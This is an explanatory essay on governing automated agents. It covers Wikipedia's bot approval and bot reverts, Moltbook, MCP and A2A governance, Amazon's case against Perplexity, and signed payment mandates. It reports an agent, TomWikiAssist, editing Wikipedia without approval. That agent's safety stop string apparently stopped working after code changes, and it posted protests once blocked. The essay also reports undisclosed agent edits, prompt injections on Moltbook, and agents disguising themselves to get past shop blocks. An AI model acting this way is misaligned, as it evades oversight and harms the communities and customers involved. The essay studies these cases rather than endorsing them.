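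In May 2007 an editor named Durin proposed deleting the approvals group as a "rather massive bureaucracy", according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. Editors kept the group but, as an experiment, let anyone with suitable experience join. The experiment ended in February 2008, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy. Candidates now advertise their nomination on several pages and go through a week-long public discussion.

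All these changes followed the community's own procedures, so they amended the existing rules rather than replacing them. The same people who notice faulty bots and complain about them also help write the rules. This may matter because, in Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers keep enforcing rules only while the rules protect their interests.

### Did the bots fight?

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues argued that Wikipedia's bots were wasting a great deal of effort on one another. They counted reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average for humans was 3. The bot average was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Successive reverts between bots were typically a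 month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The pace was slow partly because bots go through articles systematically and were then usually limited to one edit every ten seconds.

These totals exaggerate the problem, because bots edit far more than humans do. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Most of the disagreements involved bots that maintained links between language editions, which had slightly different naming rules. The researchers suggested that the underlying cause was that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

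However, bots can revert each other without disagreeing. When editors rename an article, bots update the redirects to it from other titles. If the editors later restore the old name, a bot may restore the old redirect, which counts as a revert even though both bots did their jobs. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined the purpose of the reverts in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and found that most were routine maintenance of redirects and language links. On English Wikipedia, they identified only 1.39% as fights.

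Their main example is Addbot, which in March 2013 deleted links between language editions that had become redundant after editors moved them into a shared database, Wikidata. The deletions undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in about 20 days, so a simple count would rank this cleanup as the most aggressive bot conflict ever recorded. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had filed a request in February, his thirty-second for that bot, and members of the approvals group discussed and approved it within two days. He also obtained approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where and when the bot would run.

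Geiger and Halfaker are more convincing about how much the bots fought, because they examined the reasons for the edits. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, but the two published their data and code so that others could check them. The approvals group, which had existed in some form since 2004, also contradicts the claim that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. But Tsvetkova and colleagues had found a real gap, because each of the larger editions approved bots separately while the link bots worked across all of them. They believed that Wikidata, which closed that gap by replacing many lists with one, had ended the conflict.

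### AI writing and undeclared agents

The bot policy works best when a program does one predictable task often enough for people to notice, but AI models can write whole articles at a human pace. In August 2025 English Wikipedia's editors let administrators quickly delete some AI-generated articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. An earlier guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch, but in March 2026 editors barred using language models to write or rewrite any article text. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, sees a role for agents in alerting editors to news they might miss, but "we would not let it edit directly", he said in AFP's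 *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that wrote several articles under that account name in early March, before that month's guideline took effect. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style and flagged it. The account then disclosed that it was an agent running on OpenClaw software and Anthropic's model Claude. An editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in Claude, after which the agent went quiet and another editor blocked it.

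About a week later, the agent returned to its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit, to answer a question about its purpose. The stop string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct. After it lost access to the talk page too, it gave its version of events on a blog and on Moltbook. It accepted the original block, writing "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. Its operator later said he may have suggested the protest posts.

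Under the approval rule, editors could block TomWikiAssist without judging the quality of its articles. Reaching its operator was harder because nobody could be sure the agent had named the right person, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' identities. Other agents are less open. On 19 March, editors reported HermeneuticMind, an account that made AI-written edits through home internet connections and ignored warnings until an administrator blocked it.

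A larger case came to light in October. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that it had traced a series of incidents to OpenAI's agents (Greig, 2026). The agents had attempted edits without disclosure or approval, and in some of these edits they tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. They also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. It complained about how much work the investigation took, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit sites to identify. Bot approval alone can't make all agents identifiable, because it identifies only the operators who apply.

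### Moltbook's first weeks

Moltbook looked like Reddit, with topic communities called submolts, votes on posts, and points called karma. Only agents were supposed to post, while humans could watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that an agent joined with an API key, a kind of password for programs, and that linking the agent to a human operator was optional. Agents didn't need to state a task or pass a trial. More than 150,000 registered within three days of the opening on 28 January, and the homepage later showed over 2.8 million.

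*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed, an average of 88 each. Journalists found that the same exposed system let a person post as any agent, including somebody else's, so one person could pose as a crowd. The site also had no rate limits, so a single operator could post thousands of times a minute.

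Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the breach became known, and every agent had to log in again when it returned on 3 February. Before the company acted against bot farming, four accounts posting within fractions of a second of one another had produced 32% of all comments. Bot farming fell to 0.5% of activity afterwards.

*Form Without Function* (2026) found this pattern across the site. Hard limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but the agents largely ignored softer guidance. Changing their instructions affected how much they posted, commented and spammed, but not their flattering tone or similar vocabulary. This suggests that the tone and vocabulary came from the underlying models and that no platform rule would easily remove them.

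The agents did some of the policing themselves. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they picked up each community's norms and objected in comments when others broke them. But they usually disengaged rather than pursue a quarrel, so an offender could ignore the objection without consequence. Their tendency to disengage may explain why *Form Without Function* found that agents hardly ever argued.

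Such objections posed little threat to spammers. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got around the site's checks on agents to post spam and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a post to hijack any agent that reads it. Li cites an earlier analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the site's content.

Meta agreed on 10 March to buy Moltbook, less than six weeks after the site opened, and Moltbook's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta praised the site's "novel ideas" in a statement quoted in AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). Moltbook's agents and their operators had no vote on the change of owner.

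### How much of the activity was autonomous

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this the agents had done on their own. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which makes the timing of its posts less regular.

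Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 12 and 7.6 hours have the same average but give more than 1.2. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, but only 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum needed to classify them. Of those, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

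Li used the shutdown to check the method. Agents needed a human to log them in again, so those under close human control should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% did have irregular timing. However, the shutdown could also have distorted the measure. If the calculation included a 44-hour gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for two weeks would score about 1.0, at the threshold for human influence. *Form Without Function* also found irregular timing among clearly automated accounts, although it counted comments as well as posts.

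Even a perfectly regular agent isn't independent in any strong sense, because its owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* compares the result to a "programmable persona". The conclusion that people were behind much of Moltbook's most famous content is safer than the exact percentages.

### Two ways to admit automated members

| | English Wikipedia | Moltbook in its first weeks |
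|---|---|---|
| Accountable operator | An editor's account linked to every approved bot | Link to a human optional |
| Entry | Public request, stated task, usually a trial | An API key |
| Sanctions | Complaint, block, loss of approval | Objections from other agents, then action by the company |
| Community's say | Editors write the policy and choose the approvals group | The company decided |

Wikipedia rarely needs to know how autonomous a bot is, because the bot's operator is responsible either way. During the TomWikiAssist affair, one editor remarked that it made no practical difference whether the account was an agent or a human pretending to be one. Moltbook's basic rule was that only agents may post, but nobody could verify that a poster was an agent. Signed identities like those some web crawlers use would have made it harder to post as someone else's agent, but they couldn't have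 shown whether a person had dictated the post.

The effect of a sanction also depends on what the operator stands to lose. Shoreland had years of work and 32 requests attached to Addbot's account, so a block would have hurt him. The operator of TomWikiAssist lost an account that was only days old. On Moltbook, someone with 88 agents could lose one and hardly notice.

Wikipedia's procedure would be too slow for Moltbook if every agent needed its own request. At ten minutes of a volunteer's time per request, reviewing 1.5 million agents would take 250,000 hours. Approving the 17,000 operators instead would take about 2,800 hours, which a small paid staff could manage in a few months. The staff would know less about each agent, but they could hold each operator responsible for all of its agents, about 88 on average.

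These differences don't prove that Wikipedia's entry rules caused its better record. Moltbook took in more agents in three days than volunteers could have reviewed under any rules. It was also new, whereas Wikipedia has had many years to correct its mistakes. Wikipedia's first bot appeared in 2002, about two years before the approvals group. The two sites also have different purposes. Editors can check a bot's edit against sources and a stated task, but it is hard to say what would make a Moltbook post a failure.

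The most serious confound is human labour. When Geiger and Halfaker wrote their paper, English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators, any of whom could block a bot, and many more editors who could report one. The same policy might achieve little on a site where humans only watch.

Comparing Moltbook with itself before and after the decline in bot farming avoids most of these problems. The decline supports the idea that a platform can restrain automated members by limiting what they can do. But the shutdown and the forced logins happened in the same two weeks, so the company's intervention may not explain the whole decline.

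## MCP and A2A: protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other

Wikipedia and Moltbook could restrict automated members because every edit and post passed through their own servers. Agents that work across several companies' systems have no common host, so the companies need a shared format for requests and replies. The best-known formats are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another.

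### One job, two protocols

Suppose a law firm's assistant needs an English translation of a Polish lease. The lease is in the firm's document store, which has an MCP server, a program that offers the store's functions in a standard form. The assistant's software includes an MCP client, which communicates with the server. An outside agency runs a translation agent that uses A2A.

The client already has the server's address because somebody at the firm entered it in the settings. It can request the protocol versions and features the server supports, and every server must now be able to provide this information, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). The client then requests a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. The store might offer one tool for searching and another for opening a file. The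 assistant's model chooses between them based on the descriptions, so it depends on the server's owner to write them honestly.

The client also needs authorisation to see private files. MCP relies on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. Someone at the firm signs in and approves access, and an authorisation server gives the client a code. The client exchanges the code for a token that it includes with each request. If the reply containing the code names its issuer, the client must check that name before using the code. Otherwise an attacker could trick a client that uses many servers into sending a code to the wrong one.

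The client now calls the search tool with the tenant's name. The server returns either a finished result or a request for more information. If two leases match, it can request the firm's choice, and the client repeats the original call with that choice attached.

For the translation, the assistant reads the agency's agent card, a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents can use these cards to find one another and delegate tasks without a person arranging the handover. The assistant sends the lease with its instructions, and the agency's agent opens a task with its own ID. The assistant uses the ID to check progress or answer questions until the translation arrives. It never sees which model or tools the agency used. Under MCP the assistant chose each operation, but here it gives the other agent a goal and lets it choose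 the method.

### What the protocols leave out

The job could still go badly even if every step followed both protocols. Neither protocol can establish whether the assistant should have sent a confidential lease outside the firm, whether the agency's card is accurate, or who pays if a mistranslated clause costs the tenant money. OAuth can limit the assistant to reading files, but it can't verify that the assistant is reading them for the firm rather than for someone who has hijacked it. An MCP client also reports its own name, as a web crawler does. A server can refuse an untrusted client, but the protocols have no fines, graduated penalties or appeals.

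This narrow scope helps explain why the protocols need no enforcer. A client that sends a badly formed request gets only an error message, so agreeing on a format is almost a pure coordination problem. Getting parties to give honest descriptions and take care with other people's data is harder, because one party can gain by cheating another. MCP and A2A mostly leave those problems to contracts, courts and payment systems. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols, has begun to look at some of them. It says its board set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and another on security and privacy.

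### Who holds the power

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the project introduced its first formal governance model in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation two months later, with six other large companies as founding partners (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to AlgeriaTech. The two protocols remain separate projects with their own steering committees (Forkast).

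The foundation had more than 250 members by then, but they don't have equal power. MCPowered's *Agentic AI Foundation* lists eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, but the Agentic AI Foundation membership page marks it as unavailable. The Platinum members also hold every seat on the technical committee that reviews new projects, with a representative each.

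The foundation's board handles strategy, budgets and new projects, while each protocol's maintainers decide what the protocol requires. The Model Context Protocol governance document reserves no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their positions if they change employers. Six core maintainers steer the specification with two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision. The document calls the lead role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old open-source joke, but the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder does give lead maintainers the position for life.

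Soria Parra co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and Delimarsky was working there when he became a lead maintainer in April, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic therefore has more influence than the lack of company seats suggests.

Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance document, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve each change. There are eight core maintainers, including the two leads, so a proposal needs six votes. If both leads vote for it, they need four of the other six. This vote is a weak check because the leads can remove core maintainers who disagree with them. LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, must also approve every governance change, which is a stronger check because the leads have no power over its membership.

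The comment period before a vote can be as short as five days. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that set the rule, 30 days would be excessive because core maintainers already meet every two weeks. Outsiders who don't follow those meetings could easily miss the whole period.

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* assigns the eight voting seats on its steering committee to companies, namely Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Under these rules, half the committee is a quorum and a majority of those present can make an extension official, so three companies could do so if only four attended.

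Neither arrangement gives a vote to the people whose leases, calendars and bank accounts agents handle. By Hadfield and Weingast's reasoning, rules can't neglect the interests of the participants whose cooperation sustains them. For a protocol, those participants are the developers who build clients and servers. They can refuse to adopt a new version, and MCP's open licence also lets them copy the specification and develop it separately. This gives the lead maintainers a reason to listen to developers, but it protects users only if developers speak up for them.

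### How a rule changes and how it ends

Anyone can suggest a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a formal proposal, called a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), needs a sponsor. Under MCP's *SEP Guidelines*, the sponsor is normally a working group, a set of contributors responsible for one area. The proposal's author also has to build a working prototype. The core maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or return it with comments. A proposal that finds no sponsor within 180 days becomes dormant, though its author can revive it.

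After a change to MCP is accepted, its author still has to write the specification text and finish a reference implementation. If the change affects how software behaves, someone must also write an automated test, and a separate file must link each requirement to a check or give the reason it has none. Constitutions have no equivalent tests. A court may take years to decide what a clause forbids, whereas a developer can run MCP's tests in advance. The tests cover only what software can observe, so they can detect a missing field but not a dishonest tool description.

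MCP's maintainers were slower to agree on how to retire old features. They added batching, which lets a client send several requests together, in the version of 26 March 2025 and removed it in the next version, 12 weeks later, with no warning period. They described another feature as deprecated but never gave a removal date. MCP's policy on retiring features, adopted in 2026, cites both cases. It requires features to remain for at least 12 months after the release that marks them as deprecated, though the maintainers can shorten this to 90 days for an active security risk.

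Twelve months is a long time for a two-year-old protocol. Large companies had complained at a maintainers' meeting that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt", while developers wanted to know how long their software would keep working. As a compromise, the policy allows removal after a year but does not require it.

The policy acknowledges some gaps. Official software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code for using the protocol, must warn developers about deprecated features. Developers who write their own code won't see a warning unless they read the changelog. Even SDK users who rarely update could miss the warning if their SDK supports only the newest version. The project also has no shared data on how many people use each feature, so it relies on SDK maintainers to report when a feature is hardly used.

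### The July 2026 amendment

The version of 28 July 2026 was MCP's largest revision. Until then, a client opened a connection with a handshake in which both sides agreed on a protocol version and exchanged lists of features. The server could then start a session and give the client a session number to include with every later request.

Sessions caused trouble for services that ran on several machines, because only the machine that started a session held its details. If a service assigns each request at random to one of three machines, the chance that the next five requests all reach the machine that handled the first is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. Operators had to route each client back to its original machine or let all the machines share session data. The new version is stateless, so each request carries its own protocol version and feature information, and any machine can answer it.

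Applications can still keep information between calls. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a shopping tool creates a basket and returns its ID, which the agent includes when it adds an item.

| Part of MCP | Before | Since 28 July 2026 | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Handshake, often followed by a session | Every request is self-contained | Clients, and especially servers that relied on sessions |
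| Discovery of features | Part of the handshake | A separate request, optional for clients | All servers, which must answer it |
| Questions during a call | Sent by the server over an open connection | Returned to the client, which repeats the call with the answer | Software that asks users for confirmation or details |
| Long-running tasks | Experimental part of the core | Optional extension | Anyone using the experimental version |
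| Roots, Sampling and Logging | Part of the core | Deprecated but still working | Nobody yet |

An MCP extension is an addition to the protocol that clients and servers can support or ignore. Each extension has a unique name, its own maintainers and its own version numbers, so it can change without a new version of the protocol. A working group is now drafting an extension for file transfers. If a client doesn't support it, the server should hide the tools that need it or offer an alternative, according to Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026).

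Making MCP stateless took 13 months from the proposal in June 2025. A blog post explained the plan in December 2025, and maintainers froze the text on 21 May 2026 to give developers about ten weeks for testing. SDKs in four programming languages supported the final version on its release day. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, servers that only look things up needed modest changes, while those that depended on sessions, browser state or long-running work needed a wider redesign. PPC Land (2026) reported that advertising technology companies were among those that had to rebuild their servers.

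Developers didn't all have to switch at once. SDKs may keep supporting earlier versions, and new clients can interpret some replies from old servers. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion SDK downloads a month, but download counts include repeated automatic installations and don't measure how many servers have migrated.

The release introduced the promise of twelve months' notice but removed the handshake and sessions with less notice than that. The maintainers argued that such a basic change needed a clean break and said they didn't intend to make a habit of it. They have kept the promise for Roots, Sampling and Logging. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules releases for every March and September, so the earliest version that could drop those features is the one planned for September 2027, 14 months after their deprecation.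 No new features may enter a version during its last two and a half months, which gives people time to prepare, as a DAO's timelock does.

The July revision was an amendment in Elkins and colleagues' terms, because the maintainers followed their own procedure. Its content was closer to a replacement, since a client that supports only the old version can't complete a call to a server that supports only the new one. In this respect it resembles South Korea's wholesale constitutional revisions more than a typical amendment.

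### Lessons from older protocols

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, 2008) is the best-known study of why internet protocols spread. Dave Thaler and Bernard Aboba wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF. They compared cases such as the web and Gopher, an earlier system for finding documents through menus. They found that early success depended mainly on meeting a real need and on incremental deployability, which means that early adopters benefit before everyone else has adopted the protocol. Open code and specifications helped when rival protocols were otherwise similar. Good technical design and an open process for maintaining the specification mattered less at first.

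MCP's early growth fits this account. A company that built one server could immediately reach every application with an MCP client, and the protocol spread for eight months before it had formal governance. The stateless version is harder to adopt gradually, because dropping the old version cuts off clients that still use it, and supporting both means maintaining more code.

RFC 5218 relies on a small number of cases chosen in hindsight and studies adoption more than endurance, so it can't provide hazard rates like those in the constitutional data. However, it does identify a difference between protocols and constitutions. A constitutional amendment usually binds everyone on the day it takes effect, whereas an amended protocol changes nothing until developers install it. A flexible protocol therefore needs text that is easy to change and changes that are easy for users to adopt. Having two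 lead maintainers makes MCP's text fairly easy to change, but users can adopt the changes easily only if migration takes little work.

Extensions make migration easier if they keep working. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, 2021), by Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly, explains why they often don't. A protocol may allow new values in a field, but if nobody sends one for years, developers write software that can handle only the familiar values. Nobody notices the fault until someone tries to send a new value.

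This happened to TLS, which encrypts most web traffic. An old server was supposed to respond to a newer version number by offering a version it knew, but some servers dropped the connection instead. TLS 1.3 therefore keeps 1.2 in the old version field and puts the real version number elsewhere. Browsers now send meaningless reserved values, a technique called GREASE, so that software that can't ignore unfamiliar values fails early, while its developers can still fix it easily.

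The main remedy in RFC 9170 is to use a protocol's extension mechanisms regularly, and MCP has a good chance of doing so. Each request includes its protocol version, new versions will come out twice a year, and contributors have already finished several extensions. But the July revision also put the name of the operation in a header that gateways can read, so that companies can direct or block traffic more easily. A gateway that permits only current operations will block new ones, even if the client and server both support them. RFC 9170 warns about intermediaries of this kind, and companies could reduce the problem by testing their gateways with operation names that aren't in use yet.

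The constitutional evidence on specificity was weak, and protocols suggest this may be because the value of detail depends on where it is used. Detail helps in a message format, because two developers who have never met must write software that works together. It helps less in features that only some people need, because everyone then has to maintain or at least understand them. MCP's maintainers have moved long-running tasks out of the core while adding tests for what remains. A word count would not distinguish between these two changes.

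### One standard or several

Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists at least seven other agent protocols. Some do different jobs, such as the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the programs developers write code in. Others overlap with MCP and A2A. Agentic Resource Discovery, launched this summer by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, helps agents find services, which A2A's cards and a recent MCP extension also do. An analyst at the research firm Forrester called the situation a "land grab". Control over discovery is valuable because it affects which services agents find first.

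IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025, and IBM got a seat on A2A's steering committee.

A common standard reduces the number of connections developers have to build. If 20 AI applications each needed a custom link to 500 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 links. With one standard, they would need only 520 adapters, one for each application and tool. With three standards that everyone supported, they would need 1,560, so a few standards still provide most of the saving. But each extra protocol adds code to test and another place for attackers to look, and small developers may have time to support only one.

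The argument for rival protocols is that developers need an alternative when they disagree with a protocol's maintainers. If MCP's lead maintainers veto a feature that many developers want, those developers can take the idea to another project or fork the specification. Most users probably wouldn't move to a fork, so a second protocol that already has users puts more pressure on the maintainers. Rivals also let designers test different approaches, and a flaw in one protocol doesn't affect every agent.

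Rival protocols give less protection against large companies than their number suggests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have seats on both A2A's steering committee and the foundation's governing board. A developer who leaves one protocol because of Google's influence may find that Google also has influence over the next. Extensions also allow competition, since different groups can try their own while sharing the basic format, but the core maintainers decide which ones become official.

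A common format also doesn't make it easy to change agents. An agent accumulates instructions, skills, documents and knowledge of a team's habits, and a business that switches to another supplier may have to start again. On 7 December 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion announced a consortium called Interoperable Context to address this problem. The founders promise to adopt and extend existing standards and to develop new ones together where none exist, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft Form Consortium to Make AI Agents Interoperable*. They have invited their competitors to join. Anthropic, which created MCP, and Google, which created A2A, are not among the founders.

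*英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026) reports that Notion started the effort and approached Microsoft. Notion's founder, Ivan Zhao, complained that there was no effective way to make agents' skills, memories and plugins work across products. But according to *英伟达、OpenAI、微软联手组建联盟，打破AI智能体之间的数据壁垒* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the consortium accepts in its open letter that conversation history, memory and personalisation may reasonably stay inside one agent or platform to protect privacy.

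Privacy is a good reason not to send memories to a new agent automatically, but it isn't a good reason to stop users from taking their own memories with them, because they could review the file and choose what to transfer. A standard that leaves out the accumulated history would do little for Stanger's dissatisfied customer, though it would do more for a company that wants to move its documents and working instructions.

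## Rules for agents that buy and sell

MCP and A2A set the format of an agent's requests, but each shop still decides whether to let the agent in. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court since November 2025 over whose wishes count when a customer wants an agent to shop somewhere and the shop objects.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes this description from the appeals court's opinion.

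Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and its Californian equivalent, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Amazon argued that any visit after it sent Perplexity a formal letter telling it to stop was unauthorised, even if the customer had agreed to it. The Power Ventures case was a helpful precedent, because the courts had held a company liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling (Jones Day, 2026).

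On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

At the appeal hearing, the judges were unsure who was visiting Amazon. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He said the 1986 law was "not really built" to deal with AI.

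On 4 August the court overturned the injunction. McCarthy (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool used by the customer, who reached Amazon through their own computer. Perplexity therefore hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, and whether Amazon had authorised it no longer mattered. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. They said the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

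Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, so Amazon came out of the appeal without an injunction (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon can still win the lawsuit, and it returned to the lower court with an amended complaint. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

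### What Amazon can still do

The ruling does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. The judges said they were interpreting one word, "access", on the facts before them, and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its contract with its customers.

Comet runs on the customer's computer, whereas Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in the cloud and opens its own browser there, according to PPC Land. Amazon could argue that Meta is the one accessing its store, because Meta owns the machine that connects to it. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's maker does for its users. The maker would become the legally relevant actor past some threshold that nobody has yet defined. Developers might then design their agents to stay below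 that threshold, even if running them on the customer's machine is slower or less secure.

Goldman also asks how the ruling affects customers. If they are the ones who access the store, Amazon may be able to bring claims against them. Suing a shopper would be bad publicity, but closing the shopper's account is much easier, and Resy already threatens to do this. eBay bans agent purchases that no human has reviewed, and Amazon demands that agents identify themselves. A customer who depends on an account with either company has little bargaining power.

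Amazon can also block agents by technical means without a court's approval, as it did with Muse in September, weeks after losing the appeal. Blocking gives agents a reason to disguise themselves. Suppose a disguised agent gets through a shop's filters 70% of the time. If there were no penalty for disguise, an agent that wanted only to complete the purchase would identify itself only at shops that admitted more than 70% of the agents that did so. At a shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself, an agent would have to give up the purchase to follow Amazon's rule on honest identification.

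Shopify, whose software runs other companies' online shops, has taken the opposite approach. In January 2026 it announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Google, which lets its merchants sell directly inside Google's AI products (Shopify (2026)). The difference probably reflects business models more than views about safety. Shopify earns money when its merchants make a sale, wherever the customer found them. Amazon also earns money from advertisements people see while browsing its store, and an agent doesn't look at advertisements the way a person does.

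### How a signed mandate proves what a customer approved

Even a shop that welcomes agents needs to know that the customer wanted the purchase. A payment mandate is a digital record of what the customer authorised, with a signature that others can check. Google built its Agent Payments Protocol around such mandates and launched it in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 merchants and financial institutions. The protocol was meant to create a traceable record of every transaction, as Brandom (2025) reported in *Google launches new protocol for agent-driven purchases*.

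Suppose a customer asks an agent for a waterproof jacket in size M, and the agent finds one for $92 plus $8 delivery. The shop puts the item, the size, the $100 total and the delivery address into a record and signs it, which commits the shop to that offer. The customer's phone displays the details and, when the customer approves, signs the same record with a secret key that never leaves the device. Google's original specification called the signed record a cart mandate.

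The shop can check this signature much as a website checks a crawler's, and the agent can't forge it without the key. The phone calculates the signature from the whole record, so the check fails if somebody changes $100 to $110.

Signing the basket works while the customer is available to approve it. If the customer wants the agent to wait for a sale and buy overnight, there is no basket to sign yet. The customer signs an intent mandate, which sets limits in advance, such as a waterproof jacket in size M for no more than $120 including delivery, before Friday. The agent presents the mandate with the basket it has chosen.

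The signed records would settle some disputes about this jacket and leave others open:

| What goes wrong | What the records show | Who has the weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| The shop charges $126 | The customer's limit was $120 | The shop |
| The shop sends size S | The shop signed for size M | The shop |
| A planted instruction makes the agent pay $119 when another shop charges $70 | Every limit was respected | The customer |
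| A thief approves the purchase on the customer's unlocked phone | The signature is valid | The customer, until there is proof of the theft |

The third case is the hardest because a mandate proves what the customer allowed, which may be much more than the customer wanted. Tighter limits reduce the possible loss but make the agent less useful, and with tight enough limits, buying the jacket in person would be quicker than using the agent.

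A mandate is evidence, but other rules have to determine who pays. In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. This limit may not help a customer whose agent made a foolish purchase, because the customer authorised the agent to buy. The loss could fall on the customer, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's maker, depending on contracts that most customers won't have read. Better records may even hurt customers in some of these disputes, because a shop can now support its claim with a valid signature.

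### The Personal Agent Protocol

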